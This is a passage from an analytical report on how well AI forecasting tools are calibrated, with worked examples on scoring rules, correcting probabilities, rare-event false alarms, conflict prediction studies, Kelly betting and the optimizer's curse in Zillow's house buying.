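Here n_b is the number of questions in group b, N is the total, p̄_b is the group's average forecast and ō_b is the share of its events that happened. The last two columns of the table give the same result. They differ by 6.2, 3.5, 11.0, 2.6 and 7.6 events. Dividing the sum, 30.9, by 300 gives an ECE of 0.103.

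With ten groups, Nel gets an ECE of 0.120 from the same forecasts. Wider groups hide errors, because forecasts that are too high cancel out others that are too low. Small groups exaggerate errors, because chance alone moves their points off the diagonal. If Claude's 300 forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the ECE with ten groups would still have been about 0.06 on average, so 0.120 probably overstates how poorly calibrated Claude was. ECEs from tests with different groupings or numbers of questions are not comparable.

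### Why one outcome settles so little

RAND's system gave a 20% probability to the fall of Iran's regime. What happens will be weak evidence about whether that probability was right, and it cannot refute the forecast, since a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100%. If a rival forecast had been 40%, the regime's fall would favor the rival forecast by 2 to 1, while its survival would favor RAND's by only 4 to 3 (80% against 60%).

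Even a long record gives only a rough measure of calibration. If a calibrated forecaster puts 100 unrelated events at 20%, between 12 and 28 of them will happen about 95% of the time. A tool whose 20% events really happen 27% of the time could easily produce a result in that range. A ministry that asked ten such questions a year would need a decade to collect 100 outcomes, and by then it would be using different software. Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, because a single mistaken assumption can make thirty forecasts about the same war all fail together.

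Developers test calibration on hundreds of short-term questions and have to assume that the results carry over to events like the fall of a government.

### Overconfidence in language models

The simplest evidence of overconfidence in KalshiBench comes from comparing the models' confidence in their answers with their accuracy.

| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference in points | Wrong when over 90% confident |
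|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were too confident, although with 300 questions Claude's overconfidence could be due to chance. The last column matters most to anyone who acts only on near-certain forecasts. A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time when its confidence is over 90%.

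Nel also reports much larger differences between the models, with ECEs of 0.284 to 0.395 for the other four, but these figures are unreliable. Nel asked each model to answer yes or no and then to give its confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times but gave only one number below 50. It evidently gave its confidence in its chosen answer, so the scoring treated a confident no as a confident yes. DeepSeek answered no 204 times and gave 42 numbers below 50, so it seems to have done the same on many questions. The table above avoids this problem because it counts both 5 and 95 as 95% confidence.

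The mistake also undermines two of Nel's conclusions, that only Claude did better than the base rate and that longer reasoning makes calibration worse. The finding of general overconfidence still holds, but it concerns models that their makers have since replaced.

Calibration may also depend on the topic. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced, on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, with 25 in each of six categories. Without news articles, GPT-5's ECE was 0.09 in geopolitics and 0.26 in sport. However, 25 questions are too few to show that GPT-5 is well calibrated in geopolitics. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 25 forecasts were spread evenly over five groups would have an ECE of about 0.15 by chance. GPT-4.1's scores are also suspect. Its Brier score in geopolitics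 was 0.40, although it answered 88% of the questions correctly. With that accuracy, its score could not have been above 0.34 if it had given probabilities of yes.

The study is more useful for its examples of how news can mislead a model. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, one model correctly answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it switched to yes with 65% confidence. Another question was whether applications for "MATS" would open in March. A model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme, but after reading search results it mistook it for a trucking show with the same initials. In both cases the added text was genuine, but the model gave it too much weight.

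*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) examines a task that comes before forecasting, sorting reports of past violence into categories. Four small models that anyone can download, one each from the Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, classified 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into ACLED's six categories, such as battles and violence against civilians. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.128 to 0.374, and most of the models were overconfident. When Llama's confidence was below 80% on the Cameroon events, it was right only about 15% of the time.

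These models are much weaker than those that forecasting firms use, so the results are weak evidence about a system like Cassi's. They are still relevant to statistical conflict models, which are trained on such records. If an organisation used a small language model to sort its reports to save money, the model's errors would affect every forecast based on those reports.

### Newer models

Calibration has not clearly improved with each new release. Li and colleagues compared four Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, and two older Qwen models on a total of 3,000 questions. On those with outcomes after June 2025, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for always giving the base rate. Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though its training data ran to January 2026 and could have included several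 hundred of the answers.

The researchers found a reliability of 0.012 for Opus. This is a squared gap, so it corresponds to a gap of about 11 percentage points, close to Nel's result for Claude Opus 4.5. On 34 geopolitical questions, however, Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.1, with a Brier score of 0.229 compared with 0.102. The sample is small, but a ministry that upgrades its model would be wise to test the new one on the kinds of questions it needs to forecast.

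*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested AI agents, including current models with access to tools, on the tournament's 104 matches. It reports that four leading agents made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration. A client who compared only their predictions would have missed that difference.

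One way to improve a model's calibration is to give it a market's probability for the same question. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested models on whether company executives would mention particular words in calls with investors. The forecasts were better calibrated when the model treated the market's probability as a starting point to evaluate. This method can't be used for questions that have no market.

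### Systems that hedge too much

The AIA Forecaster's uncorrected forecasts are underconfident, meaning they are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues found that even when the outcome was certain, the underlying models often output a probability of 95%, with the explanation that something unexpected might happen.

Bridgewater's researchers think the likely cause is training with human feedback, in which the developer trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Nel suggests that the same training causes overconfidence, because people prefer answers that sound confident. Both are plausible, but neither paper tests its explanation.

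Part of the difference may arise because Nel scored single answers, while the AIA Forecaster averages ten. If nine agents find a decisive document and say 90%, and the tenth misses it and says 20%, the average is 83%, which is too cautious even though most of the agents had it right. Combined human forecasts are too cautious in the same way. Alur and colleagues' correction also improved the superforecasters' combined forecasts, and the best setting was almost the same as the one Bridgewater uses for its AI.

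Hedging can also hide a model's lack of information. The errors of the four Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75 after the training cutoff, up from 0.53 before it. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shared tendency to stay near the base rate when the models have no information. If they are right, agreement among several versions of Claude is weak evidence that a forecast is correct.

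### Correcting the probabilities

Overconfidence and hedging call for opposite corrections, and Platt scaling can make either:

$$p' = \sigma(a + b \cdot \text{logit}\,p)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. Values of b below 1 pull forecasts towards 50%, and values above 1 push them away from it. The constant a corrects a general bias towards yes or no. For example, with b = 1 and a = −0.5, a forecast of 50% becomes 38%.

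A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is 2.197. With a = 0 and b = 0.6, this is multiplied by 0.6 to give 1.318, which corresponds to a probability of about 79%. Bridgewater uses a = 0 and b = √3 (about 1.73).

| Original forecast | b = 0.6, for an overconfident tool | b = √3, for a hedging tool |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 67% |
| 80% | 70% | 92% |
| 90% | 79% | 98% |

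The usual way to choose a and b is to use the values that would have worked best on past questions. Temperature scaling, a simpler version, adjusts only b. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces the formula with a series of steps fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, and requires only that a higher original forecast never receives a lower corrected one. None of these methods reverses the order of two forecasts, so they improve calibration but can't make a tool better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

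Alur and colleagues took the value of √3 from earlier theoretical work by other researchers because they were wary of tuning the system to one set of questions. A value of 2.27 would have scored slightly better on the test. The correction improved the Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076, and most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. It also makes some forecasts worse. If the system gives a 40% chance to an event that then happens, the correction will have lowered that forecast to 33%.

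For the conflict reports from West Africa, adjusting only b improved the Brier score by less than 0.001. Muki and Owolabi had much more success with isotonic regression, which cut the score by 27.7% in Cameroon and 17.2% in Nigeria. Some overconfidence remained after correction. Mistral's confidence was at least 90% for 53% of the events in Cameroon, but only 81% of those answers were right.

A correction can also take account of the question. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small language model to read a question and another model's forecast and produce a range of plausible probabilities. It learned from both outcomes and the amount of disagreement among human forecasters. The corrected forecasts were generally better calibrated than with traditional methods. The width of the range was also a better guide to likely errors than the original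 model's stated confidence, so an analyst could use it to decide which forecasts need a closer look.

### When conditions change

A correction is based on a tool's past errors, so it helps only while the tool keeps erring in the same way. Suppose a tool forecasts whether ceasefires will last another month. In a calm period, 92% of the ceasefires to which it gives an 80% chance hold. The ministry adopts b = √3, which turns 80% into 92%, matching the outcomes. Then a regional war breaks out. The tool takes in the news, uses the same base rates and still gives 80%, but now only 65% of such ceasefires hold.

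The correction makes the forecast 27 points too high instead of 15, which raises the part of the Brier score due to poor calibration from about 0.02 to 0.07. In the calm period, the same correction had lowered that part by only about 0.014. The ministry can't quickly fit a new correction because it first needs enough outcomes from the war.

The AIA Forecaster is a mild example of how a correction fitted to one set of questions can work less well on another. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to an older set of forecasting questions, the Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.1104. This correction improved the score only about half as much as one fitted to ForecastBench questions. Isotonic regression lost nearly all its advantage and scored 0.1134. A flexible method can fit past questions closely, but it also fits chance patterns that don't recur.

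Ordinary changes over a few months seem manageable. Dai and colleagues trained on questions with outcomes before April 2025 and tested on outcomes from August 2025 to January 2026, and their method still helped. However, they excluded sport, weather and cryptocurrency, and half a year of mixed questions is a much easier test than the start of a war. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions among the field's unsolved problems. Until researchers solve it, a vendor's claim that its tool is well calibrated applies only to the period and questions on which the vendor measured it.

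### What overconfidence costs an investor

An investor who believes a forecast also has to decide how much to bet on it. The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, gives the share of capital that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, where the investor wins or loses the amount staked, the rule is

$$f = 2p - 1$$

Here p is the probability of winning and f is the share of capital to stake. If the true chance is 55%, the investor should stake 10%. The average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is then

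$$g = 0.55 \ln(1.1) + 0.45 \ln(0.9) \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5%. After 100 bets with 55 wins, $100 has become about $165.

Now suppose the investor's AI tool is overconfident and says 65%. The Kelly rule then gives a stake of 30%, and growth becomes

$$g = 0.55 \ln(1.3) + 0.45 \ln(0.7) \approx -0.016$$

Capital now shrinks by about 1.6% per bet, so the same 55 wins and 45 losses turn $100 into about $20. The tool picked the side more likely to win in every bet, but the investor still lost most of the money because recovering from a 30% loss takes a 43% gain.

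The errors are not symmetrical. An investor who believes a 55% chance is 60% stakes 20% of their capital and makes almost nothing. If the tool gives a cautious estimate of 52.5%, the investor stakes 5% and their capital still grows by nearly 0.4% per bet, about three quarters of the best possible rate. This is why many investors who use the rule stake only half of what it recommends.

A correction with a = 0 and b = 0.32 would have turned the tool's 65% into 55% and restored the right stake, provided that the tool's present errors resembled its past ones. A fund also holds many positions that can lose money on the same day, so large stakes are more dangerous there than in this example of separate bets. Software that places its own bets may also fail to stick to a sensible stake, even when its probabilities are sound. The four agents in the World Cup test largely agreed on who would win but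 differed sharply in betting discipline.

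## Rare events with unequal costs of error

Invasions, coups and market crashes are rare, and failing to prepare for one usually does far more harm than preparing for one that never comes. A forecasting tool can have an excellent average score and still be no help with such events, because there are too few of them to affect the average much.

### How average scores hide rare events

Suppose the chance of an attack on a district is 1% each week. One forecaster always answers 0%. Another always answers 1%, which is exactly right. Their expected Brier scores are

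$$0.01 \times 1^2 + 0.99 \times 0^2 = 0.0100$$

$$0.01 \times 0.99^2 + 0.99 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0099$$

The first forecaster rules out every attack and loses only 0.0001 by it. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Even a perfect forecaster's score includes the first term. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is tiny when p and q are both small. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 3% adds 0.0004 to the score, while a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.00008. The 3% forecast therefore gets the worse Brier score, although a commander who believes the 0.1% forecast is more likely to leave the district undefended.

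The logarithmic score treats these errors differently. It is the average of −ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. In this example, the expected score is 0.056 for a forecast of 1%, 0.065 for 3% and 0.070 for 0.1%. For 0% it is infinite, because the penalty is infinite if an attack occurs. This is a good reason never to forecast 0%, but it also means that one bad forecast can ruin an otherwise good record.

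The share of correct answers is a worse measure than either score. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a program that always answers "no" is right with probability 1 − p, which here is 99%.

The same problem affects model training. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents ShapeFinder, a model of conflict deaths, explains that a model trained to minimise its average error is unlikely to predict a new conflict, because the reward for a rare success is too small compared with the risk of being wrong. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues, 2025) notes that one well-known type of statistical model detects well under half of conflicts, and that its overall performance mostly reflects how rare conflict is.

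### False alarms

Suppose a tool monitors 100 districts for 100 weeks, or 10,000 district-weeks, and attacks occur in 1% of them. The tool raises an alarm before 90% of the attacks, and also in 5% of the district-weeks without an attack.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. Statisticians call this share the tool's precision. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because quiet weeks are 99 times as common as weeks with an attack. The general formula is

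$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,p}{h\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the base rate. Half of the alarms would be real only if the tool's false-alarm rate fell from 5% to about 0.9%.

The tool is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 15% and silence lowers it to about 0.1%. But the tool is right in only 95% of district-weeks, while a program that never raises an alarm would be right in 99%.

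The same tool looks far better in a place where attacks are common.

| Base rate of attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 82% |

This is one reason conflict models seem to work during a war and fail in peacetime. The tool can be identical in the first and last rows. A vendor that tested its product in a war zone can't promise the same precision to a client monitoring a peaceful border.

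False alarms waste time and money, and after dozens of them people may ignore a real one. However, some alarms that look false point to a real danger. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) forecast violence in north-eastern Nigeria in 2015 that mostly didn't come, because the Nigerian army began a hard offensive against the jihadist group Boko Haram that February. The long-term risk remained, so resources sent there might not have been wasted. This is a reasonable defence of a single forecast, but a developer could use it to excuse any false alarm. The remedy is to give a probability with each alarm and check the tool's calibration over many cases.

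### When a small probability is worth acting on

Suppose reinforcing a district for a week costs $20,000 and would prevent an attack that costs $1 million. Call the cost of acting C, the loss it prevents L and the probability of an attack p. Doing nothing costs pL on average, and acting costs C. Acting is therefore worthwhile if

$$pL > C \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Reinforcing the district is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above the ratio C/L, which is 2% in this example. If the probability is 1%, the expected loss is $10,000, which is less than the $20,000 cost of reinforcing. If it is 3%, the expected loss is $30,000, and reinforcing is worth the cost. The two forecasts lead to opposite decisions, even though they would look much the same in a briefing.

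The threshold also shows how many false alarms are tolerable. The next table gives the total cost of three policies over the 10,000 district-weeks, with reinforcement at $20,000 and at $200,000 a week.

| Policy | Total cost at $20,000 | Total cost at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never reinforce | $100m | $100m |
| Reinforce after every alarm | $21.7m | $127m |
| Always reinforce | $200m | $2,000m |

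At the lower price, following the tool cuts the cost by more than three quarters, even though 85% of its alarms are false. At the higher price, acting is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 20%. An alarm means a 15% chance, so the commander would do better to ignore it.

An investor can use the same rule to decide whether to buy protection against a crash. If a contract costs $20,000 and pays $1 million in a crash, it is worth buying on average when the probability of a crash is above 2%. An investor who would go bankrupt in a crash should buy it even at a somewhat lower probability, because the rule gives every dollar equal weight, and a dollar matters more to someone facing bankruptcy.

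The rule assumes that the action prevents the entire loss. If reinforcements prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 4%, and a 3% chance no longer justifies sending them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that a decision maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change the probability. Estimating that effect requires a causal forecast.

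Someone also has to decide the value of L, which in war includes lives. Two ministers who accept the same 3% forecast can disagree about whether to act because they value the possible losses differently. A tool that outputs alarms instead of probabilities has a built-in threshold, so its developer has already made part of that decision. A client should ask for the probabilities, or at least find out what the threshold is.

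### Telling 1% from 3%

If a 1% chance and a 3% chance would lead to opposite decisions, a buyer would want to know whether events that a tool puts at 1% really have a 1% chance or a 3% chance. Checking this takes many forecasts. If the tool gave 1% to each of 50 independent events, the most likely number to happen would be zero if the tool is right and one if the true chance is 3%, which is too small a difference to show which chance is correct.

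Suppose a tool gives each of 300 possible events a 1% chance. About three should happen if the tool is right, and about nine if the true chance is 3%. A buyer who rejects the 1% estimate when at least seven happen will do so about 3% of the time if the estimate is right and about 80% of the time if the true chance is 3%. A few hundred forecasts are therefore enough for a reasonable test if the events are independent.

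A tool that makes weekly forecasts for 100 districts produces 300 in three weeks, but checking it would take longer because neighbouring districts and successive weeks are related. A tool that gives the annual risk of invasion for 30 countries needs at least ten years to produce as many. Developers can therefore check small probabilities of roadside attacks much more easily than small probabilities of war between states. A ministry might sensibly treat a 1% forecast of war as anything from almost zero to a few percent, and ask whether its decision would change within that range.

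### Raven Sentry

The US military used an AI tool called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan until 2021. Thomas Spahr described it in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, and it has since often been cited as an example of successful AI warning. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) cites its predictions as evidence of the "clear advantages" AI could bring to geopolitical forecasting, but gives no figures for their accuracy.

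Kushwaha and colleagues cite Spahr's article but are more careful. They think the tool's use of open-source information specific to Afghanistan seems to have succeeded. But they add that it also depended on human intelligence, and that too few details are public to judge whether the approach would work elsewhere.

Raven Sentry's reported accuracy of 70% could mean several things. It might mean that attacks followed 70% of its warnings. With attacks in only 1% of district-weeks, that would be remarkable precision, but a tool could achieve it by issuing ten warnings and getting seven right, even if it missed 93 of 100 attacks. It might mean that warnings came before 70% of attacks. That measure leaves out false alarms, so a tool could score 100% by warning every district every week. Or it might mean that 70% of all the tool's answers were correct, which would be far worse than the 99% it would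 score by never issuing a warning.

A tool's accuracy also depends on the size of the area and the length of the period. If insurgents attacked somewhere in a province in 70% of fortnights, a tool that predicted an attack there every fortnight would be right 70% of the time without any intelligence. Afghanistan had been at war for decades, so base rates this high are quite possible in its most violent provinces.

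Raven Sentry may still have been useful, since a warning with 70% precision about a particular town in a particular week would have been extremely valuable. But an army that wants to copy the tool should first ask for its hits, misses and false alarms, and for the results of a simple rule such as "expect an attack where there was one last month".

### A test on 660 conflict cases

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) reports enough detail to count the false alarms. The study asked two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, whether conflict deaths in a given country would rise above 130% of their recent level over a 30-day period. The test covered 660 cases in 22 countries, and 132 of the cases were escalations. Nemkova compared the language models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs were 11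 facts about recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were increasing, and did not include the country's name. Nemkova trained the regression on earlier months from the same countries.

Nemkova also sorted the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event. Myanmar has 0.29 articles per event and Israel has 63.9. The group with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) had 120 cases but only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. The counts below follow from the study's precision and hit rates for that group.

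| Forecaster | Escalations caught, of 5 | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2 | 33 | 70% |
| Rule: "yes" if deaths are already rising fast | 3 | 18 | 83% |
| Logistic regression | 5 | 17 | 86% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers but was useless as a warning system, because it answered "no" in all 120 cases, including the one for Israel's escalation in October 2023. The regression caught all five escalations but also raised 17 false alarms. By the threshold rule, acting on its alarms would be better than doing nothing if the action cost less than about 23% of the loss it prevented.

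With only five escalations, though, catching all of them is compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 50%. In the other 18 countries, the regression caught 73 of 127 escalations. About 31% of its alarms there were real, only slightly better than the 24% chance of escalation in a country picked at random.

In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama made the opposite mistake to GPT-4o's and answered "yes" in all 210 cases. It caught all 53 escalations but could not tell a dangerous month from a quiet one. The study ranks forecasters by F1, a measure that combines precision and hit rate:

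$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{hit rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{hit rate}}$$

Llama scored 0.403 in these countries and the regression 0.400, so the abstract's claim that the regression beat both language models in every group is overstated. The near-tie also shows a weakness of F1, which is that a model that always predicts escalation gets a respectable score where escalations are common. F1 also doesn't account for how much harm a miss or a false alarm does to the user.

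The comparison was also unfair to the language models, because they received only the name of the country and the dates, while the regression had data on the latest violence. When Nemkova gave GPT-4o the number of violent events in three earlier months, it caught three of the five escalations in the heavily covered countries, with 24 false alarms. But in the least covered countries it caught only eight of 53 escalations, down from 32 without the data. Nemkova concludes that language models can't interpret such data properly. That may be true of these two models, but the regression still had better information, because its data were more recent and included deaths, which the question was about.

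Both models are old and neither could search for news, so the study is weak evidence about the systems that recently caught up with superforecasters. An escalation in this study is also not necessarily a war, since a rise from ten deaths to 14 would count. The most useful lesson for buyers is that an inexpensive regression is a good baseline, and a vendor's tool is of little value if it can't beat that baseline on the countries the client cares about.

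### Predicting the start of a war

Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that all models appear unreliable at predicting the onset of a new conflict. He argues that the available data often leave out what triggers a crisis. For example, growing inequality may be less likely to trigger a crisis than a change in how people perceive it, and perceptions are hard to quantify. Social media posts might reveal them, but Jack Rooney, who runs the intelligence firm Aldebaran, says disinformation campaigns have made such posts less reliable.

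Some models can't predict a new war even in principle. ShapeFinder relies entirely on past violence, so it always predicts that a region with no recent conflict nearby will stay peaceful. It can predict that fighting will spread to a peaceful area next to a war zone, but spread is also hard to forecast. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* missed violence as it spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan.

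Adding economic or climate data may help less than one would hope. Kushwaha and colleagues grouped violent events in Africa into 5,659 chains of related fighting and compared them on 22 indicators, including income, rainfall, population and distance to roads. The chains fell into three clear types, from major unrest to small sporadic clashes, but knowing the type removed less than 0.1 of the roughly 1.3 bits of uncertainty about how many people would die. Although this finding concerns the size of conflicts, not their onset, it shows that indicators can give a convincing picture of where different kinds of conflict occur and still have almost no predictive value.

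Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed officials, academics and companies and concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They compare the problem with weather forecasting, where even a rare cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that meteorologists understand well. Wars have fewer precedents, and their triggers can depend on one person, such as the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. They suggest using AI to track the conditions that make conflict likely and to work out what might immediately follow a shock. Language models have since improved greatly, but better reasoning can't reveal a decision that a leader has not yet made.

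In an interview, one academic questioned whether even a correct risk score adds much. If a model predicts that Denmark will be stable in two years and Niger will not, most policymakers would say they already knew. Easy comparisons like this also raise a model's AUC, a measure of how well it tells likely events from unlikely ones. A ministry should therefore ask how well the model distinguishes a dangerous year in Niger from an ordinary one.

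Balakrishnan and colleagues propose checking whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks or the Arab Spring from the information analysts had at the time. This would be a poor test by itself, because a program that always predicted disaster would pass it and a language model's training data would include the answers. Their later suggestion, to include conflicts that never broke out, is much better. *The geometry of conflict* proposes changing the scoring as well. A model would first predict whether any violence will occur and then how much, with a large separate reward for correctly predicting an onset in a quiet area.

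### The 2026 war in the Middle East

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a conflict that was not in their training data, the war that began with Israeli and American strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and asked the models 42 questions. For each question, the models received only news published before the relevant moment.

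On the eve of the strikes, the models' forecasts correctly indicated that war was close, but they differed on what the talks in Geneva meant. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer was that the American build-up had created its own momentum and that Washington was unlikely to put sanctions or diplomacy first. The answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave diplomacy a higher chance and described the build-up mainly as leverage. Gemini's answer to an earlier question about strikes had just described the same build-up as real preparation for a campaign, so its interpretation depended partly on the question.

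This is weak evidence that AI can warn of a new war. The forces were already in place, and the test began only one day before the attack. One of the three questions for that day included the name of the American operation. More importantly, every moment tested came from a crisis that did lead to war. A model that predicted war in every crisis would have seemed just as perceptive, so we can't tell from this test how many false alarms these models would raise in a decade of threats and troop movements.

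The researchers scored each answer as 1 minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a perfect answer scores 1 and answering 50% every time scores 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects such as energy prices (0.79) and worst on the spread of the war and on political leadership (0.67 each). This is plausible, because the closure of a gas plant has more predictable effects than the appointment of a new supreme leader. But the scoring method rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues warn that bold answers can inflate the scores, and they don't regard the test as a benchmark.

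Some of the models' forecasts also look like false alarms. On 3 March, with nine countries already involved, all five models gave a high probability to further expansion. On that day's three questions, Claude scored 0.35 and Gemini 0.42, both worse than if they had answered 50% each time. Much of what they predicted had evidently not happened by the researchers' cutoff, at least a week later. Some of it could still have happened afterwards, and several questions were only about whether something "could" occur, which makes the outcomes hard to judge.

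Before the first strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution. As attacks on energy facilities spread and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed, they instead predicted a messy pause caused by economic damage and weapons shortages. By 6 March, most predicted that the pause would come in four to eight weeks, with a lasting settlement much later. The revised forecast was roughly right, since an uneasy truce was in place by May, but a government that had relied on the first forecast would have prepared for a quicker and cleaner war than the one that happened.

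## How acting on forecasts creates new errors

Forecasts that are right on average can still mislead the people who act on them, because people usually choose the option with the best forecast, and that forecast is often too optimistic. Acting on a forecast can also change the event it was about. For example, when many investors act on similar forecasts at once, their trades move the price.

### The optimizer's curse

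Suppose an investor chooses among ten houses that will each sell for exactly $400,000. A forecasting tool estimates the prices with random errors that have a standard deviation of $10,000, so about two thirds of its estimates are within $10,000 of the truth. The tool is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero. But the investor picks the house with the highest estimate, and that estimate is too high by about $15,400 on average.

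*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people take uncertain estimates at face value and choose the option with the best estimate, that option tends to turn out worse than estimated. Having more options makes the gap larger.

| Number of equally valuable houses | Average error of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | $5,600 |
| 3 | $8,500 |
| 10 | $15,400 |
| 100 | $25,100 |
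| 1,000 | $32,400 |

The problem matters more with AI because an investor can easily evaluate 1,000 houses instead of ten. All the houses in this example are worth the same, so she loses money only if she relies on the estimate when deciding how much to pay.

When the options differ in true value, the chosen one is more likely to be the best, and the error shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that paper, give results for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the values are equal, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall is 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart. The original paper understated these last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

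The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose a commander has five plans, each with a 50% chance of success, and the errors in the forecasts have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. On average, the highest forecast will be about 62%. A commander who requires at least a 60% chance will therefore often approve a plan whose actual chance is 50%. A fund that picks the best of 20 trading strategies by their backtests has the same problem. If all 20 are worthless and luck gives their measured annual returns a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best will show a return of about 9% on average.

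Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for options of that kind. In the simplest version, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{v} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

Here x is the tool's estimate, μ is the average value of comparable houses, τ is the standard deviation of their true values and σ is the standard deviation of the tool's error. Suppose comparable houses are worth $400,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000. If the tool's error has a standard deviation of $10,000, an estimate of $440,000 is corrected to $432,000. A second house is estimated at $445,000, but it is an unusual building, and the standard deviation of the tool's error is $20,000. Its estimate is corrected to $422,500, so the investor should prefer the first house.

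A perfectly calibrated tool needs no such correction, because its estimates already account for error. For a war plan, however, it is hard to identify comparable cases, let alone estimate how much they vary. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a similar analysis that its author and colleagues published a year after Smith and Winkler.

### Zillow's house-buying business

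The American property website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, repaired and resold houses. Fortune (2021) quoted Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, acknowledging that the business depended on accurate forecasts of prices three to six months ahead. Zillow Group (2021) announced on 2 November that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

The company had just reduced the book value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It bought 9,680 houses that quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down comes to about $31,000 per house bought.

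Zillow's buying was open to a worse kind of selection than the optimizer's curse, because owners also chose whether to sell, and they knew about problems that Zillow's estimate could miss, such as a damp cellar or noisy neighbours. They could refuse an offer that undervalued their house and had good reason to accept one that overvalued it. Even a tool that is perfectly calibrated across all houses will therefore, on average, overestimate the ones whose owners accept.

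Suppose the errors again have a standard deviation of $10,000, and the company offers $12,800 less than its estimate to leave room for a profit. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept any offer above that, they accept 10% of offers, and the company overpays for those houses by $4,700 on average. The next table adds an error that affects the whole market.

| Estimates for the whole market | Offers accepted | Average overpayment per house | Total overpayment per 100 offers |
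|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 too low | 1% | $3,400 | $3,900 |
| Right on average | 10% | $4,700 | $47,000 |
| $10,000 too high | 39% | $7,000 | $274,000 |

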